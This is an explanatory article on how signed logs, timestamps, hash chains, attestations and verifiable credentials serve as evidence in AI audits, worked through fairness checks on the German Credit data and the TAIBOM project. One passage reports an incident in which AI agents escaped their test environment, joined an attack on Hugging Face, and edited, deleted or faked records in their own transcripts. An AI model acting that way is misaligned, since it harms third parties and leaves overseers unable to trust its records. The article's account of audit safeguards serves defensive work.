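# Verifiable credentials, signed audit logs and attestation as evidence about AI systems

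## What an auditor needs to know and the tools that package the evidence

Verifiable credentials, signed audit logs and attestations package a record of an event so that people who did not witness it can check the record later. Computer security engineers developed them to date documents, protect server logs and monitor the certificates that web browsers use to recognise websites. Researchers, standards bodies and companies now apply them to AI, mainly to model test results and to the logs of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools and takes many steps by itself.

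Suppose that a hospital wants to buy a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The seller shows it a document: in a test last March the model had to catch at least 98 per cent of the urgent messages, and it caught 98.6 per cent. Nobody from the hospital was there. In compliance work the 98 per cent requirement goes by the name of a control, meaning a safeguard or requirement that someone can test. The document reports a control result: what the tester measured, on what, against which threshold and with what verdict. Before the hospital relies on it, an auditor has to settle these questions:

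- Is this the same model? The seller may have retrained it in May and kept the name.
- Who states the result? The seller's own engineers, a laboratory that the seller pays and a public regulator have different reasons to be generous.
- Has anyone changed the document since March? Swapping two digits turns 96.8 into 98.6.
- When did the tester write it, and in what order did things happen? A pass mark that the seller picked after seeing the score is worth little.
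- Did the seller leave anything out? The model may have failed five earlier tests.
- Did the test really run as described?
- Does the result support the claim? If every test message came from one clinic and in one language, a high score there may mean little for a hospital across the country.
- Does the result still hold in October?

Companies seldom publish enough to settle these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information about the most capable AI systems rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. It also warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and it calls for audit findings to state the conditions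 under which they are valid. Some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the case for outside audits, but the hospital still faces the gaps they describe.

### Fingerprints, shared codes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that such a function h be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find a collision, which is two different inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). The American standard for these functions, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), covers SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes. It turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. People call a hash a fingerprint because changing even one letter changes the whole value.

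If the March document contains the fingerprint of the model file that the tester used, the hospital can check whether it has received the same model by computing the fingerprint of its own file and comparing the two. A match means the files are identical, byte for byte. A customer who only reaches the model over the internet can't make this comparison because they don't have the file.

Two computers may store the same test record with its fields in a different order or with an extra space. The hashes will then differ even though the content agrees, so an honest record can look forged. To prevent this, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a step before hashing called canonicalisation, in which everyone rewrites the record into one agreed form, with rules for the order of fields, character encoding, times and attachments. The step is part of a recording architecture for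 agents that the working paper proposes but does not test.

A fingerprint also gives no protection against tampering if it is sent with the document, because anyone who changes 96.8 to 98.6 can compute a new fingerprint and replace the old one. A secret key prevents this, and there are two ways to use one.

In the simpler method, the sender and the receiver share a key and mix it into the hash of each message to produce a message authentication code, of which HMAC is a common kind. If the seller and its test laboratory share a key, the laboratory can tell that a record came from someone who holds it. This does not help the hospital, because it would need the key to check the code, and anyone who has the key, including the seller, can produce valid codes for fabricated records. Schneier and Kelsey built a log on such codes in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).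 An outside reviewer cannot check the log's last code alone and has to send it to a trusted machine that holds the starting key, then accept its result. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter conclude that logging schemes with shared keys lack public verifiability and do not suit tasks such as public financial auditing.

A digital signature uses two keys. The laboratory signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. The hospital can therefore verify the record without being able to forge it, and the laboratory cannot easily disown it later. In practice, the signer hashes the document and signs the hash.

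*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026), a preprint by an author at a company that works on such systems, proves two security properties of combining hashes with a signature. Kao's software hashes k separate aspects of an event, such as the inputs, outputs and configuration of one model run, and signs the k hashes together. If one signed item passed the check for two different events, at least one aspect would have to differ between them and still produce the same hash, which is a collision. So an attacker's chance of making one item serve for two events is at most k times the chance of finding a collision, and that chance is negligible for a good hash function. A companion theorem shows that, without the key, nobody can feasibly forge a valid item for an event that the signing software never handled.

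Kao's forgery theorem uses a definition in which the attacker may submit any events to the signer and succeeds only by producing a valid signature for an event outside that set. If an employee types an invented test result into the signing software, it therefore counts as properly signed. Kao's claim that valid evidence can come only from "honest executions" is stronger than the theorem. A signature also shows only which key signed these exact bytes, so the hospital still has to learn from another source who controlled that key in March.

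### Dates and order

A timestamping service can certify a document's date without seeing the document or keeping records. The client sends only a hash, which acts as the document's fingerprint, and the service adds the date and time, signs the combination and returns it. This avoids most of the problems with leaving a copy with a trusted party. Haber and Stornetta call that approach a digital safety-deposit box and note that the keeper can read the document, has to store it, may lose or garble it, and may lie about the date. Engineers today usually follow the RFC 3161 specification for trusted timestamps.

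A timestamp shows that a document existed no later than the stated time. Haber and Stornetta note that it is in general evidence only against back-dating, since any amount of time may pass between writing a document and stamping it. If the seller stamps its test plan, with the 98 per cent pass mark, on 1 March and the result on 14 March, the hospital knows that the plan existed by 1 March. It can't tell whether the test came afterwards, because the seller could have run the test in February, looked at the score and then written the plan.

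Showing that something happened after a given moment requires a different method. In a follow-up paper with Bayer and Haber, Stornetta (1992) states that the document must report events that nobody could have predicted. For instance, the tester could use a lottery draw on 10 March to choose which messages go into the test. A record that correctly reflects the draw must have been made after it.

All this assumes an honest timestamping service. Haber and Stornetta's main idea was a way to do with less trust, by making each timestamp depend on the ones before it. The certificate for the nth request has the form

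C_n = (n, t_n, ID_n, y_n; L_n), with L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})),

where t is the time, ID the client's number, y the fingerprint that the client submitted, H a hash function and L the link to the previous certificate. The service cannot post-date a document, because a certificate for next Tuesday has to contain pieces of requests that will arrive just before next Tuesday. It cannot easily back-date one either: the certificates that follow the false date would have to contain pieces of the document, and other clients already hold those certificates. A sceptic can call the next client in line and compare. The authors thought that the only remaining fraud was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They were too confident. Just, in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, later demonstrated how a single user could back-date a timestamp in collusion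 with the service.

The same linking works for any series of records, and in its plain form it is called a hash chain. Kao writes it as

ℓ_j = H(ℓ_{j−1} ‖ ev_j),

where ev_j is the jth record, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and ℓ_0 is a row of zeros. Take three records from the March test: the plan, the model's raw answers and the score. The value ℓ_1 depends on the plan, ℓ_2 on the plan and the answers, and ℓ_3 on all three. If someone edits the plan in June, all three values change, and anyone who noted down ℓ_3 in March will find that it no longer fits.

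However, someone other than the seller must hold the latest hash, as a checkpoint. A seller who keeps the only copy of the chain can edit the plan, recompute every hash and show the hospital a valid chain. Removing records from the end is even easier, because the first two links of a three-link chain also form a valid chain. Checkpoints help only if their holders compare them. Kao proves that two different series of records cannot feasibly end in the same hash, but a dishonest keeper can maintain two valid-looking series with different endings and show one to the hospital and the other to the regulator.

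A long chain is also slow to check, because proving that one record belongs to it means recomputing every hash that follows. A Merkle tree avoids this. The keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, represents the whole collection. To prove that a record is in the collection, the keeper provides only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that record to the root. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an example in which three such hashes connect the first of seven records to the root. For a million records, about twenty would be enough.

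These tools are a generation older than their use on AI. Haber and Stornetta worked at Bellcore, an American telecommunications laboratory, and had patent disputes and laboratory notebooks in mind. Their 1992 paper added hash trees. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the linked method since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, where nobody can withdraw it unnoticed. Schneier and Kelsey, whose work appeared in journal form as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), applied the hash chain to machines that an intruder might seize. After every entry the machine derives a new key from the old one and destroys the old one, so an intruder who arrives at noon cannot forge the morning's entries. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in public logs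 of website certificates. The logs let the rightful owner of a web address notice when an authority has issued a certificate to an impostor, though they do not prevent it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) documents the later design. The step to AI came with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which asked developers to replace statements of principle with verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It compared audit trails for AI with aircraft flight recorders, judged the trails immature, and urged standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses.

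### Three things that people call attestation

Timestamps and chains protect a record once it exists. Such a record can contain an attestation, a term with three meanings that buyers easily confuse.

Software engineers use "attestation" to mean a signed statement about an artefact or a process. A company's build server might sign a statement that process B produced the file with fingerprint A from ingredients C. Two open formats, DSSE for the signed envelope and in-toto for the statement inside, serve this purpose in the software supply chain. The recipient gets the signer's claim in a form that nobody else can alter undetected.

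Chip designers use "attestation" to mean a measurement made by hardware, usually called remote attestation. A processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. This lets a remote party learn which program is running without trusting the machine's owner, though it must trust the manufacturer. Kao's evidence format can optionally include a hash of such a measurement.

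An accountant's attestation is a professional opinion. The accountant examines evidence against stated criteria and signs a conclusion that indicates how much assurance it offers. Brundage and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and report mainly on the properties of one system. At the highest, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which they equate with current best practice, as the starting point for frontier AI, and acknowledge that the two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

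If the seller tells the hospital that the March test "has an attestation", the value of that claim depends on which of these kinds the seller means. A build server can sign thousands of statements in an hour, and a chip can report the fingerprint of a badly designed test as accurately as that of a good one. Only the accountant's kind includes a judgement on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and that judgement requires a person willing to risk being publicly wrong.

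### The credential, and how the tools nest

A verifiable credential is a standard envelope for such claims. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted the current version as a Recommendation in May 2025. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as an assertion about a subject, and a credential as a set of claims by one issuer. The credential becomes verifiable when the issuer secures it cryptographically, typically with a signature. A holder keeps it and presents it to a verifier. The specification's stock example is a university that certifies a graduate, who shows the certificate to an employer. A subject can also be a thing, so in the hospital's case the laboratory would be the issuer, the model the subject, the seller the holder and the hospital the verifier.

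The arrangement lets the seller show the same evidence to many customers, and the laboratory's signature makes any change by the seller detectable. But the standard lets any company or individual issue credentials, so a seller can issue one about its own product, which a careless reader could mistake for outside confirmation.

Sporny and colleagues distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. The verifier checks that the format is correct, that the signature is valid and, where the issuer offers a status check, that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential. The status check can help show whether the March result still holds, but only if the laboratory revokes the credential once the model changes. Sporny and colleagues also write that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims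 encoded therein". Validation is the verifier's own decision that the claims are good enough for its purpose, and the standard does not prescribe how to make that decision.

The tools package the evidence in layers. The laboratory's credential contains separate hashes of the model file, the set of test messages and the model's raw answers, along with claims such as the score of 98.6 per cent against a threshold of 98. The laboratory signs the claims and hashes together. The credential may also contain the hash of an earlier record, such as the test plan of 1 March, which links the two in a chain. A timestamping service can then date the credential, and the laboratory can enter it in a public log built on a Merkle tree. The hospital checks these layers from the outside in. It looks up the log entry, checks the date and the signature, then hashes the model file on its own disk and compares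 the result with the hash in the credential. Somebody also has to keep every file that was hashed. If the raw answers are lost, their hash still proves that some file once existed, but nobody can study it.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes working software with most of these layers. It records what an AI agent does in a run and seals the record with a signature in the DSSE format, an RFC 3161 timestamp, an entry in a Merkle log and a signed statement about which secrets it has redacted. In the author's tests, the verification step rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. The same evaluation measured how much of the evidence expected from each scenario reached the package, and the score was 0.652 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty of 0.064 over ten scenarios. The software captured every expected call to a model or tool, but it does not yet capture some other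 kinds of event. A package can therefore pass verification while lacking about a third of the expected evidence. This is a preprint by a single author about his own experimental system, which makes the low completeness score more believable than the perfect tampering result.

### Intact, authentic, complete, true

The NovaFabric result separates two properties that people tend to confuse when they see a green tick on a screen. An auditor needs to distinguish four such properties. Integrity means nobody has changed the record since it was written. Authenticity means the record comes from the party it names. Completeness means the record leaves out nothing it should contain. Truth means events happened as the record describes.

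The hospital's document can fail on any one count and pass on the others. If someone at the seller's office edits a genuine laboratory report, checking the signature will expose the change. The seller could also write a report in the laboratory's name and leave it unaltered. That report would have perfect integrity, but its signature would not verify with the laboratory's public key. Cryptography handles both cases well.

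It helps much less when the laboratory itself signs a false score, or when its testing software has a fault and everybody signs in good faith. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. Schneier and Kelsey say their method protects only the entries written before an attacker takes control of the logging machine, because after that it will write whatever the attacker wants. In a 2006 message, Kelsey repeated that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Travis H. (2006) answered that message on a cryptography mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

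Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environment and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Copies of the hashes kept outside the agents' reach would have exposed later edits to records already captured. They would not have exposed a faked call that was recorded as genuine, because it would have received a valid hash like any other.

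Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish from the record itself, because a missing entry leaves nothing to check. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, though theirs can reveal it afterwards, provided the machine eventually reports to a trusted one. Sequence numbers and chains help detect entries that someone wrote and then removed, but not a test that nobody logged. If the seller ran six tests in March and opened a file only for the last, the chain for that file has no gap. Brömme's check for missing events therefore depends on an independent source that defines which events to expect. For the hospital, that source might be the laboratory's booking calendar, or an invoice for six days of computing time when the seller has shown only one day's results.

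## A credit-scoring model's fairness checks written as machine-readable results

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) complain that most teams keep their control results in slide decks, risk registers and hand-written reports, so an auditor who asks for proof gets evidence that is six months old. They want training software to record the results itself, in a format that other software can read. They use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a computer-security format maintained by NIST and required by FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies.

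The paper is a preprint. Its lead author, Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, has a commercial interest because he founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the software in the paper. His three co-authors work at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and declare no competing interests. The software is free and open source, but Venturalítica has announced a cloud product for businesses to go with it.

### From a catalogue of controls to a list of repairs

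OSCAL divides compliance work into linked files. A catalogue lists controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply in a particular setting, such as credit scoring under the EU AI Act. A component definition describes how a tool implements them. The assessment plan sets out what the assessor will test, when and against which criteria, and the assessment results record the values, times and verdicts. Failures go into a "plan of action and milestones", which tracks the repairs.

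Each file refers to the one before it. As Iorga describes in *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models*, the results import the assessment plan, the assessment plan imports a system security plan, the security plan imports the profile, and the profile imports the catalogue. An auditor can start at a failed test and follow the references back to the requirement.

NIST counts seven kinds of file, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues count six because they leave out the system security plan. The omission matters for checking that the evidence concerns the right system, since NIST ties results to a system through the assessment plan, which has to identify that system. The sample plan in Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a public walkthrough of the credit-scoring test, has a title, a version number and a set of controls, but does not identify a model. An auditor would need something else, such as a hash of the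 model file, to connect the results to the model on sale.

### What one control contains

An OSCAL control has an identifier, a description and a list of named properties. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI. Their example is a check for gender bias in loan data, and its policy file uses these ten:

| Property | Value in the gender check | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | disparate impact | Selects the function that computes the number |
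| Operator | ≥ | Sets the direction of the comparison |
| Threshold | 0.8 | Sets the pass mark |
| Severity | high | Ranks the control for reporting |
| Lifecycle phase | training | Sets when the check runs |
| Enforcement mode | block | Sets what happens on failure |
| Risk | R-042 | Points to an entry in the risk register |
| Treatment | T-017 | Points to the planned countermeasure |
| Threshold justification | EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978) | Gives the reason for the pass mark |
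| Risk acceptance criterion | at least 0.80 after mitigation | States how much remaining risk is tolerable |

The other six cover the evaluation's method, frequency and target (a dataset, a model or a whole system), the company policy and objective behind it, and any consultation with the people affected.

When the check runs, the software looks up the metric, computes it on the data and compares the value with the threshold. It records the value as an "observation" and the verdict as a "finding". If the control fails, the software also adds a risk entry and an item for the repair plan. It then halts the training run in "block" mode, raises an alert in "warn" mode, or only makes a log entry in "monitor" mode.

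The justification is the most useful addition for an auditor, because it lets them question the reason for the pass mark. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote the four-fifths rule for hiring, and generally treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's as evidence of discrimination. An auditor could reasonably ask whether that rule suits a European lender. But the software can't judge a justification, and the walkthrough's policy file doesn't include one for age, where the pass mark is only 0.50.

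### What the software hashes and whether it signs

According to the paper, the software computes SHA-256 hashes of the training data, the test data and the finished model's weights. It also records the installed software packages and their versions, the hardware, and the structure of the training script.

In Venturalitica's *Probes Reference*, the developer passes in the paths of the input and output files to fingerprint. The sample run in the walkthrough passes in none, but Venturalitica states there that the run captures hashes of the data and policy files. A separate "integrity" fingerprint covers only the operating system, the Python version and the working folder. Replacing the data file inside the same folder would change none of these, although Venturalitica claims that the fingerprint would reveal a swapped dataset.

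Neither the paper nor the documentation describes a signature on the results. The software saves them as ordinary files on the developer's computer, and its documented hashes do not cover them. Anyone with access to the folder could therefore change a failing 0.286 to 0.786, and an auditor who received only the folder would have no cryptographic way to detect the change.

The software package that developers download comes with a signed in-toto statement and an entry in a transparency log. These help to show where the package came from but do not cover anything it later writes. Creative Destruction Lab's *Venturalitica*, a promotional profile, also mentions a signed bill of materials, which lists a system's components rather than test results. To sign the results, a company would have to add its own step, such as issuing them as a verifiable credential.

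### The test on German loans

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the software on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loans from the 1970s, 700 of which borrowers repaid as agreed. They ran three checks on the data, trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of an outcome), and ran two checks on its predictions.

| Check | Stage | Result | Required | Verdict |
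|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | before training | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Gender disparate impact | before training | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Age disparate impact | before training | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| Accuracy | after training | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
| Gender demographic parity difference | after training | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

Disparate impact is a ratio. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, defines it as

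Pr(favourable outcome | disadvantaged group) / Pr(favourable outcome | advantaged group).

The 0.818 ratio was calculated before training, when there were no predictions, so it compares outcomes already in the data and does not measure how the model treats women. The last row gives the difference between the groups in the model's rates of favourable predictions, which was 1.2 percentage points.

The authors credit that small gap to reweighting, in which each training example gets the weight

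w = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y),

where g is the borrower's group and y the outcome. Women make up 31 per cent of the data and good loans 70 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, women with good loans would make up 21.7 per cent. They make up 20.1 per cent, so each of them gets a weight of about 1.08, and each woman who defaulted gets about 0.85. The paper says that the gap "dropped" to 0.012 but gives no earlier figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The age failure remained because the reweighting dealt only with gender.

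A model that approved everybody would pass both checks on the model, because it would be right on 70 per cent of the 1,000 loans and have no gender gap. It would still be a terrible model for a bank. The dataset's documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), sets the cost of accepting a bad customer at five times that of rejecting a good one, whereas accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

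The class-imbalance check has a different fault. According to the policy file, it requires the smaller class to make up at least 20 per cent of the data. That share is 30 per cent here, but the software reports 0.429, which is the size of the smaller class (300) divided by that of the larger (700). By that measure, a dataset whose smaller class made up only 17 per cent would also pass.

There is little evidence for the approach in general. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran one other test, on a ready-made model that outlines organs in CT scans. The test produced 37 rows of results, but the paper includes none of the scores. They did not test language models or monitor a system in use, and they report no trial in which an outside auditor used the files.

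### Two answers to one gender check

The paper reports a gender result of 0.818, but its breakdown by group gives a "positive rate" of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787. That is below 0.80, so the same control would fail, and in "block" mode it would stop the training. The paper does not explain the difference between 0.818 and 0.787.

Both figures, 0.818 and 0.787, appear to come from the full public dataset. The walkthrough computes its 0.818 on all 1,000 loans. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men, which gives the breakdown's rates of 35.16 and 27.68 per cent. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports the same rates as the shares of bad customers. So the "positive" outcome in the breakdown is failing to repay, and 0.787 is the men's default rate divided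 by the women's. With repayment as the favourable outcome, the rates are 64.8 per cent for women and 72.3 per cent for men, and their ratio is 0.897, which passes comfortably.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that everyone in the data had already received a loan, so the data contain no approval rates. Cilla's blog post about the same test, *The EU AI Act is an infrastructure problem, not a legal one*, mistakenly calls the two percentages approval rates, which would mean the bank had favoured women.

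That still leaves 0.818 unexplained. The likely answer lies in the column that the software used. The walkthrough tells it to read "gender" from Attribute 9, which combines sex with marital status. Under the labels in the 1994 documentation, the records in the public file divide as follows:

| Label in Attribute 9 | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
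| Women, divorced, separated or married | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| Men, married or widowed | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |
| Men, single | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |

The lowest share divided by the highest is 0.818, which matches the published figure to three decimals. If the software computed the ratio this way, the published gender result compares divorced or separated men with single men. Neither the paper nor the documentation confirms that it did.

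So the same 1,000 loans yield 0.787, 0.818 or 0.897, depending on which outcome counts as favourable and who belongs to which group. A signature would have protected any of these numbers equally well. The authors also checked their files against NIST's official schema, but a schema tests only the form of a file, so a wrong ratio can pass. The breakdown by group exposed the problem, and the authors rightly say an auditor needs it in addition to the verdict.

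To recompute a result, an auditor needs the exact rows of data, the version of the metric's code that ran, and the definitions of the groups and the favourable outcome. Venturalitica's *API Reference* lists seven fields per result: the control's identifier and description, the metric, the value, the threshold, the operator and the verdict. None of them identifies the rows, the groups or the favourable outcome. For this test, the authors point to a public package containing the policies, the script and the evidence. A real bank could not publish its customers' loans, so its auditor would need access to them.

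The age result shows why these definitions matter. Cilla describes it as a gap between younger and older applicants, but the walkthrough supplies age in years and sets no boundary between young and old. If the software treated each year of age as a separate group, a few borrowers could have produced the 0.286.

The version of the code also matters. The download page for version 0.6.10 shows the built-in loan demonstration passing all three checks, while the expected result in the walkthrough is two passes and a failure. The auditor should also ask where the numbers came from, because the software accepts values the developer computed elsewhere. Unless strict mode is on, the software skips any control it cannot compute, so the auditor has to compare the results with the plan to see whether any check is missing.

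An auditor could match every hash and reproduce the gender check's 0.897 exactly without learning whether women and men repaid at different rates. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the dataset, reports severe errors in the original's coding information. Single men and women who are not single share one code, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the column for sex and marital status.

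## The TAIBOM project: issuing results as verifiable credentials

The file that records the credit-scoring model's failed age check has no signature and does not identify the model on sale. A British project, TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), works on both problems. The software company NquiringMinds leads the project, with partners including the University of Oxford, the standards body BSI and BAE Systems. *TAIBOM*, the project page of the public funder UKRI, lists grants that add up to about £1.1 million.

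Software companies draw up bills of materials, or lists of components, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can look up which of their products contain it. These lists describe some parts of AI systems poorly, above all the training data and the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. TechWorks' *SBOM and TAIBOM* (2025), a report of a talk by NquiringMinds' chief executive Nick Allott, mentions two more difficulties. Developers can retrain a model after someone has certified it, and different organisations often own the data, train the model and run the finished system.

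### Components as linked, signed objects

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, describe each ingredient as an object with its own hash, version and signature. Applied to the credit-scoring model, the objects would be:

- **Training data:** the loan file's name, location, hash, licence and time of last access.
- **Training code:** the hash of the training script, with a list of the software packages it uses and their known vulnerabilities.
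- **Trained system:** the combination of that data and that code, which produced the weights.
- **Configuration:** the weights together with the settings of the system.
- **Inference system:** the configuration together with the code that computes scores for new applicants. This is what the bank runs.

Signatures also cover the links between objects. An auditor can start from the system the bank runs and follow the links back through the weights to a particular loan file. If someone later finds a flaw in a package that the training script used, the same links show which models it may have affected.

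Hashing the weights alone would not be enough. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two deployments of the same weights are the same model but can behave differently in context. For example, a bank could lower its cut-off score for loans without changing the weights. TAIBOM would expose that change if the signed configuration or code includes the cut-off.

Safronov and colleagues also claim that their method helps detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A hash comparison would reveal examples planted after the owner signed the file, but not those already in it. For datasets too large to sign in full, they suggest signing hashes of a sample of the blocks, which makes small changes easy to miss. If the sample covers one block in a hundred, an attacker who alters a single block at random has a 99 per cent chance of escaping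 notice.

### Which version of the credential standard

The objects describe what a system consists of, but test results and other claims about it also need a format. TechWorks' *What's in the box?* (2024) explains that the project chose W3C verifiable credentials because claims about security must be impossible to forge or alter, and recipients need to see where a claim comes from to decide how far to trust it. TechWorks, a partner in the project, also calls the credentials a mature standard. Its sample claims include a model's benchmark score and a statement that a dataset "is poisoned in a particular way", which a seller is unlikely to volunteer. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* describes an earlier system that stores a model's bill of materials as a credential alongside the model.

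The project's choice of W3C credentials is not entirely firm. Safronov and colleagues never mention them in their paper, and the report of Allott's talk describes the approach as technology agnostic and allows "verifiable credentials or digital certificates". None of these texts names a version of the standard. *Standards and specifications for the W3C Verifiable Credential Data Model* says version 1.1 became a Recommendation in March 2022. That version was still current when TechWorks wrote in November 2024, and version 2.0 was a draft, so the "mature" standard was presumably 1.1.

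The claims themselves changed little in version 2.0, and EBSI, a European blockchain infrastructure that issues credentials, describes the data model as largely unchanged. Version 2.0 renames "issuanceDate" to "validFrom" and "expirationDate" to "validUntil". The first line of a credential must now point to a new W3C vocabulary, so a credential written for version 1.1 does not conform to version 2.0. The most important change is that version 2.0 separates the claims from the method of signing them, so developers can change the signature scheme without redesigning the claims.

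### The failed age check, field by field

Suppose the bank hires an outside test house, which repeats the age check on 2 March 2026 and gets the same result as the published one. The table shows how the test house could express this result in version 2.0. The standard defines the fields, except for the details of the claim, which the test house would have to define. The dates, names and position in the status list are invented.

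| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| @context | W3C's version 2.0 vocabulary and a vocabulary for fairness tests | Defines the terms |
| type | Verifiable credential; control result | Shows what kind of document this is |
| issuer | The test house's web identifier | Shows who makes the claim |
| validFrom | 2 March 2026 | Starts the validity period |
| validUntil | 31 August 2026 | Ends it |
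| credentialSubject: id | An identifier built from the SHA-256 hash of the loan file | Shows what the claim is about |
| credentialSubject: claim | Age disparate impact 0.286; required above 0.50; fail | States the result |
| evidence | Address and hash of the full results file | Leads to the underlying record |
| credentialStatus | Position 94,210 in the test house's revocation list | Shows where to look for a withdrawal |
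| proof | Signature and the name of the key | Lets others check the issuer and the text |

The credential's subject is the loan file because the software ran the age check on the data before training. Under TechWorks' proposal, a claim about a dataset would use the dataset's hash as its identifier, while a claim about the performance of certain weights would need the hash of the weights and information about the code that runs them. TAIBOM's links then connect the loan file to the model.

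The claim should also state where the boundary between young and old lies, because the published result omits it. The W3C standard does not require the claim to include this boundary. Version 2.0 of the standard requires an issuer and a subject, but validity dates are optional, according to the compliance report from Blockcerts, a project that makes credential software. A credential without an end date never expires, so the auditor has to decide how old a result may be.

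### Checking it step by step

An auditor who receives this credential would go through these steps, most of them with software:

1. Check that the credential has the right format and all the required fields.
2. Look up the test house's public key, using the key name in the proof and the issuer's identifier.
3. Check the signature. If anyone has changed 0.286 to 0.786, the check fails here.
4. Compare today's date with the validity period.
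5. Download the test house's status list and look up the credential's position.
6. Look for the test house on the auditor's own list of issuers that it accepts for fairness tests.
7. Hash the loan file and compare the result with the subject. Then hash the weights on the bank's server and follow TAIBOM's signed links from them back to the same loan file.
8. Read the claim.

The status list in step 5 follows W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, a standard for announcing that an issuer has suspended or revoked a credential. The list is a row of ones and zeros with a place for each credential. In a revocation list, a one means the issuer has withdrawn the credential. *Credential Status & Revocation*, documentation from the credential software company walt.id, gives a minimum of 131,072 entries, which would take up 16 kilobytes before compression at one bit each. An auditor downloads the whole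 list, so the test house can't tell which credential the auditor is checking.

The genuine credential passes the first seven steps, and in step 8 the auditor reads that the data failed the age check. A purchasing system that treats a verified credential as proof of a passed check would still approve the data.

Each row of this table shows one possible problem with the credential or the way the bank uses it, assuming everything else is in order.

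| Situation | Signature | Dates | Status | Accepted issuer | Hashes and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has retrained the model on newer loans | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| The credential has expired | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| The test house has revoked the credential | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| The auditor does not know the issuer | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

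The signature is valid in all four situations, so software that checks nothing else would accept every one of them.

Retraining is the hardest change to detect. The credential is still true of the old loan file, and the bank can hand over that file with a matching hash. The auditor finds the mismatch only by starting from the weights now on the server, which no longer link back to the old file. If the bank has retrained the model on the same loans, the age result still applies to the data, but the bank needs a new signed link to the new weights.

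An expired credential is still evidence of what the test house found in March, but it no longer counts as a current statement. The end date is only the issuer's guess about how long the result will stay relevant, and the bank could replace the data the day after the test. The status list lets the test house respond to changes it hears about. The test house can suspend the credential while it investigates a complaint and revoke it if it finds a mistake.

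The signature looks equally valid whether an unknown issuer is a good laboratory that the auditor has never dealt with or an employee of the bank who has just generated a key under the name "European Fairness Laboratory".

### What the format adds to a signature

The test house could sign its results file and email it to the bank, and the signature would protect the file as well as a credential would. A credential adds conventions that let strangers use the result without asking the test house what it means.

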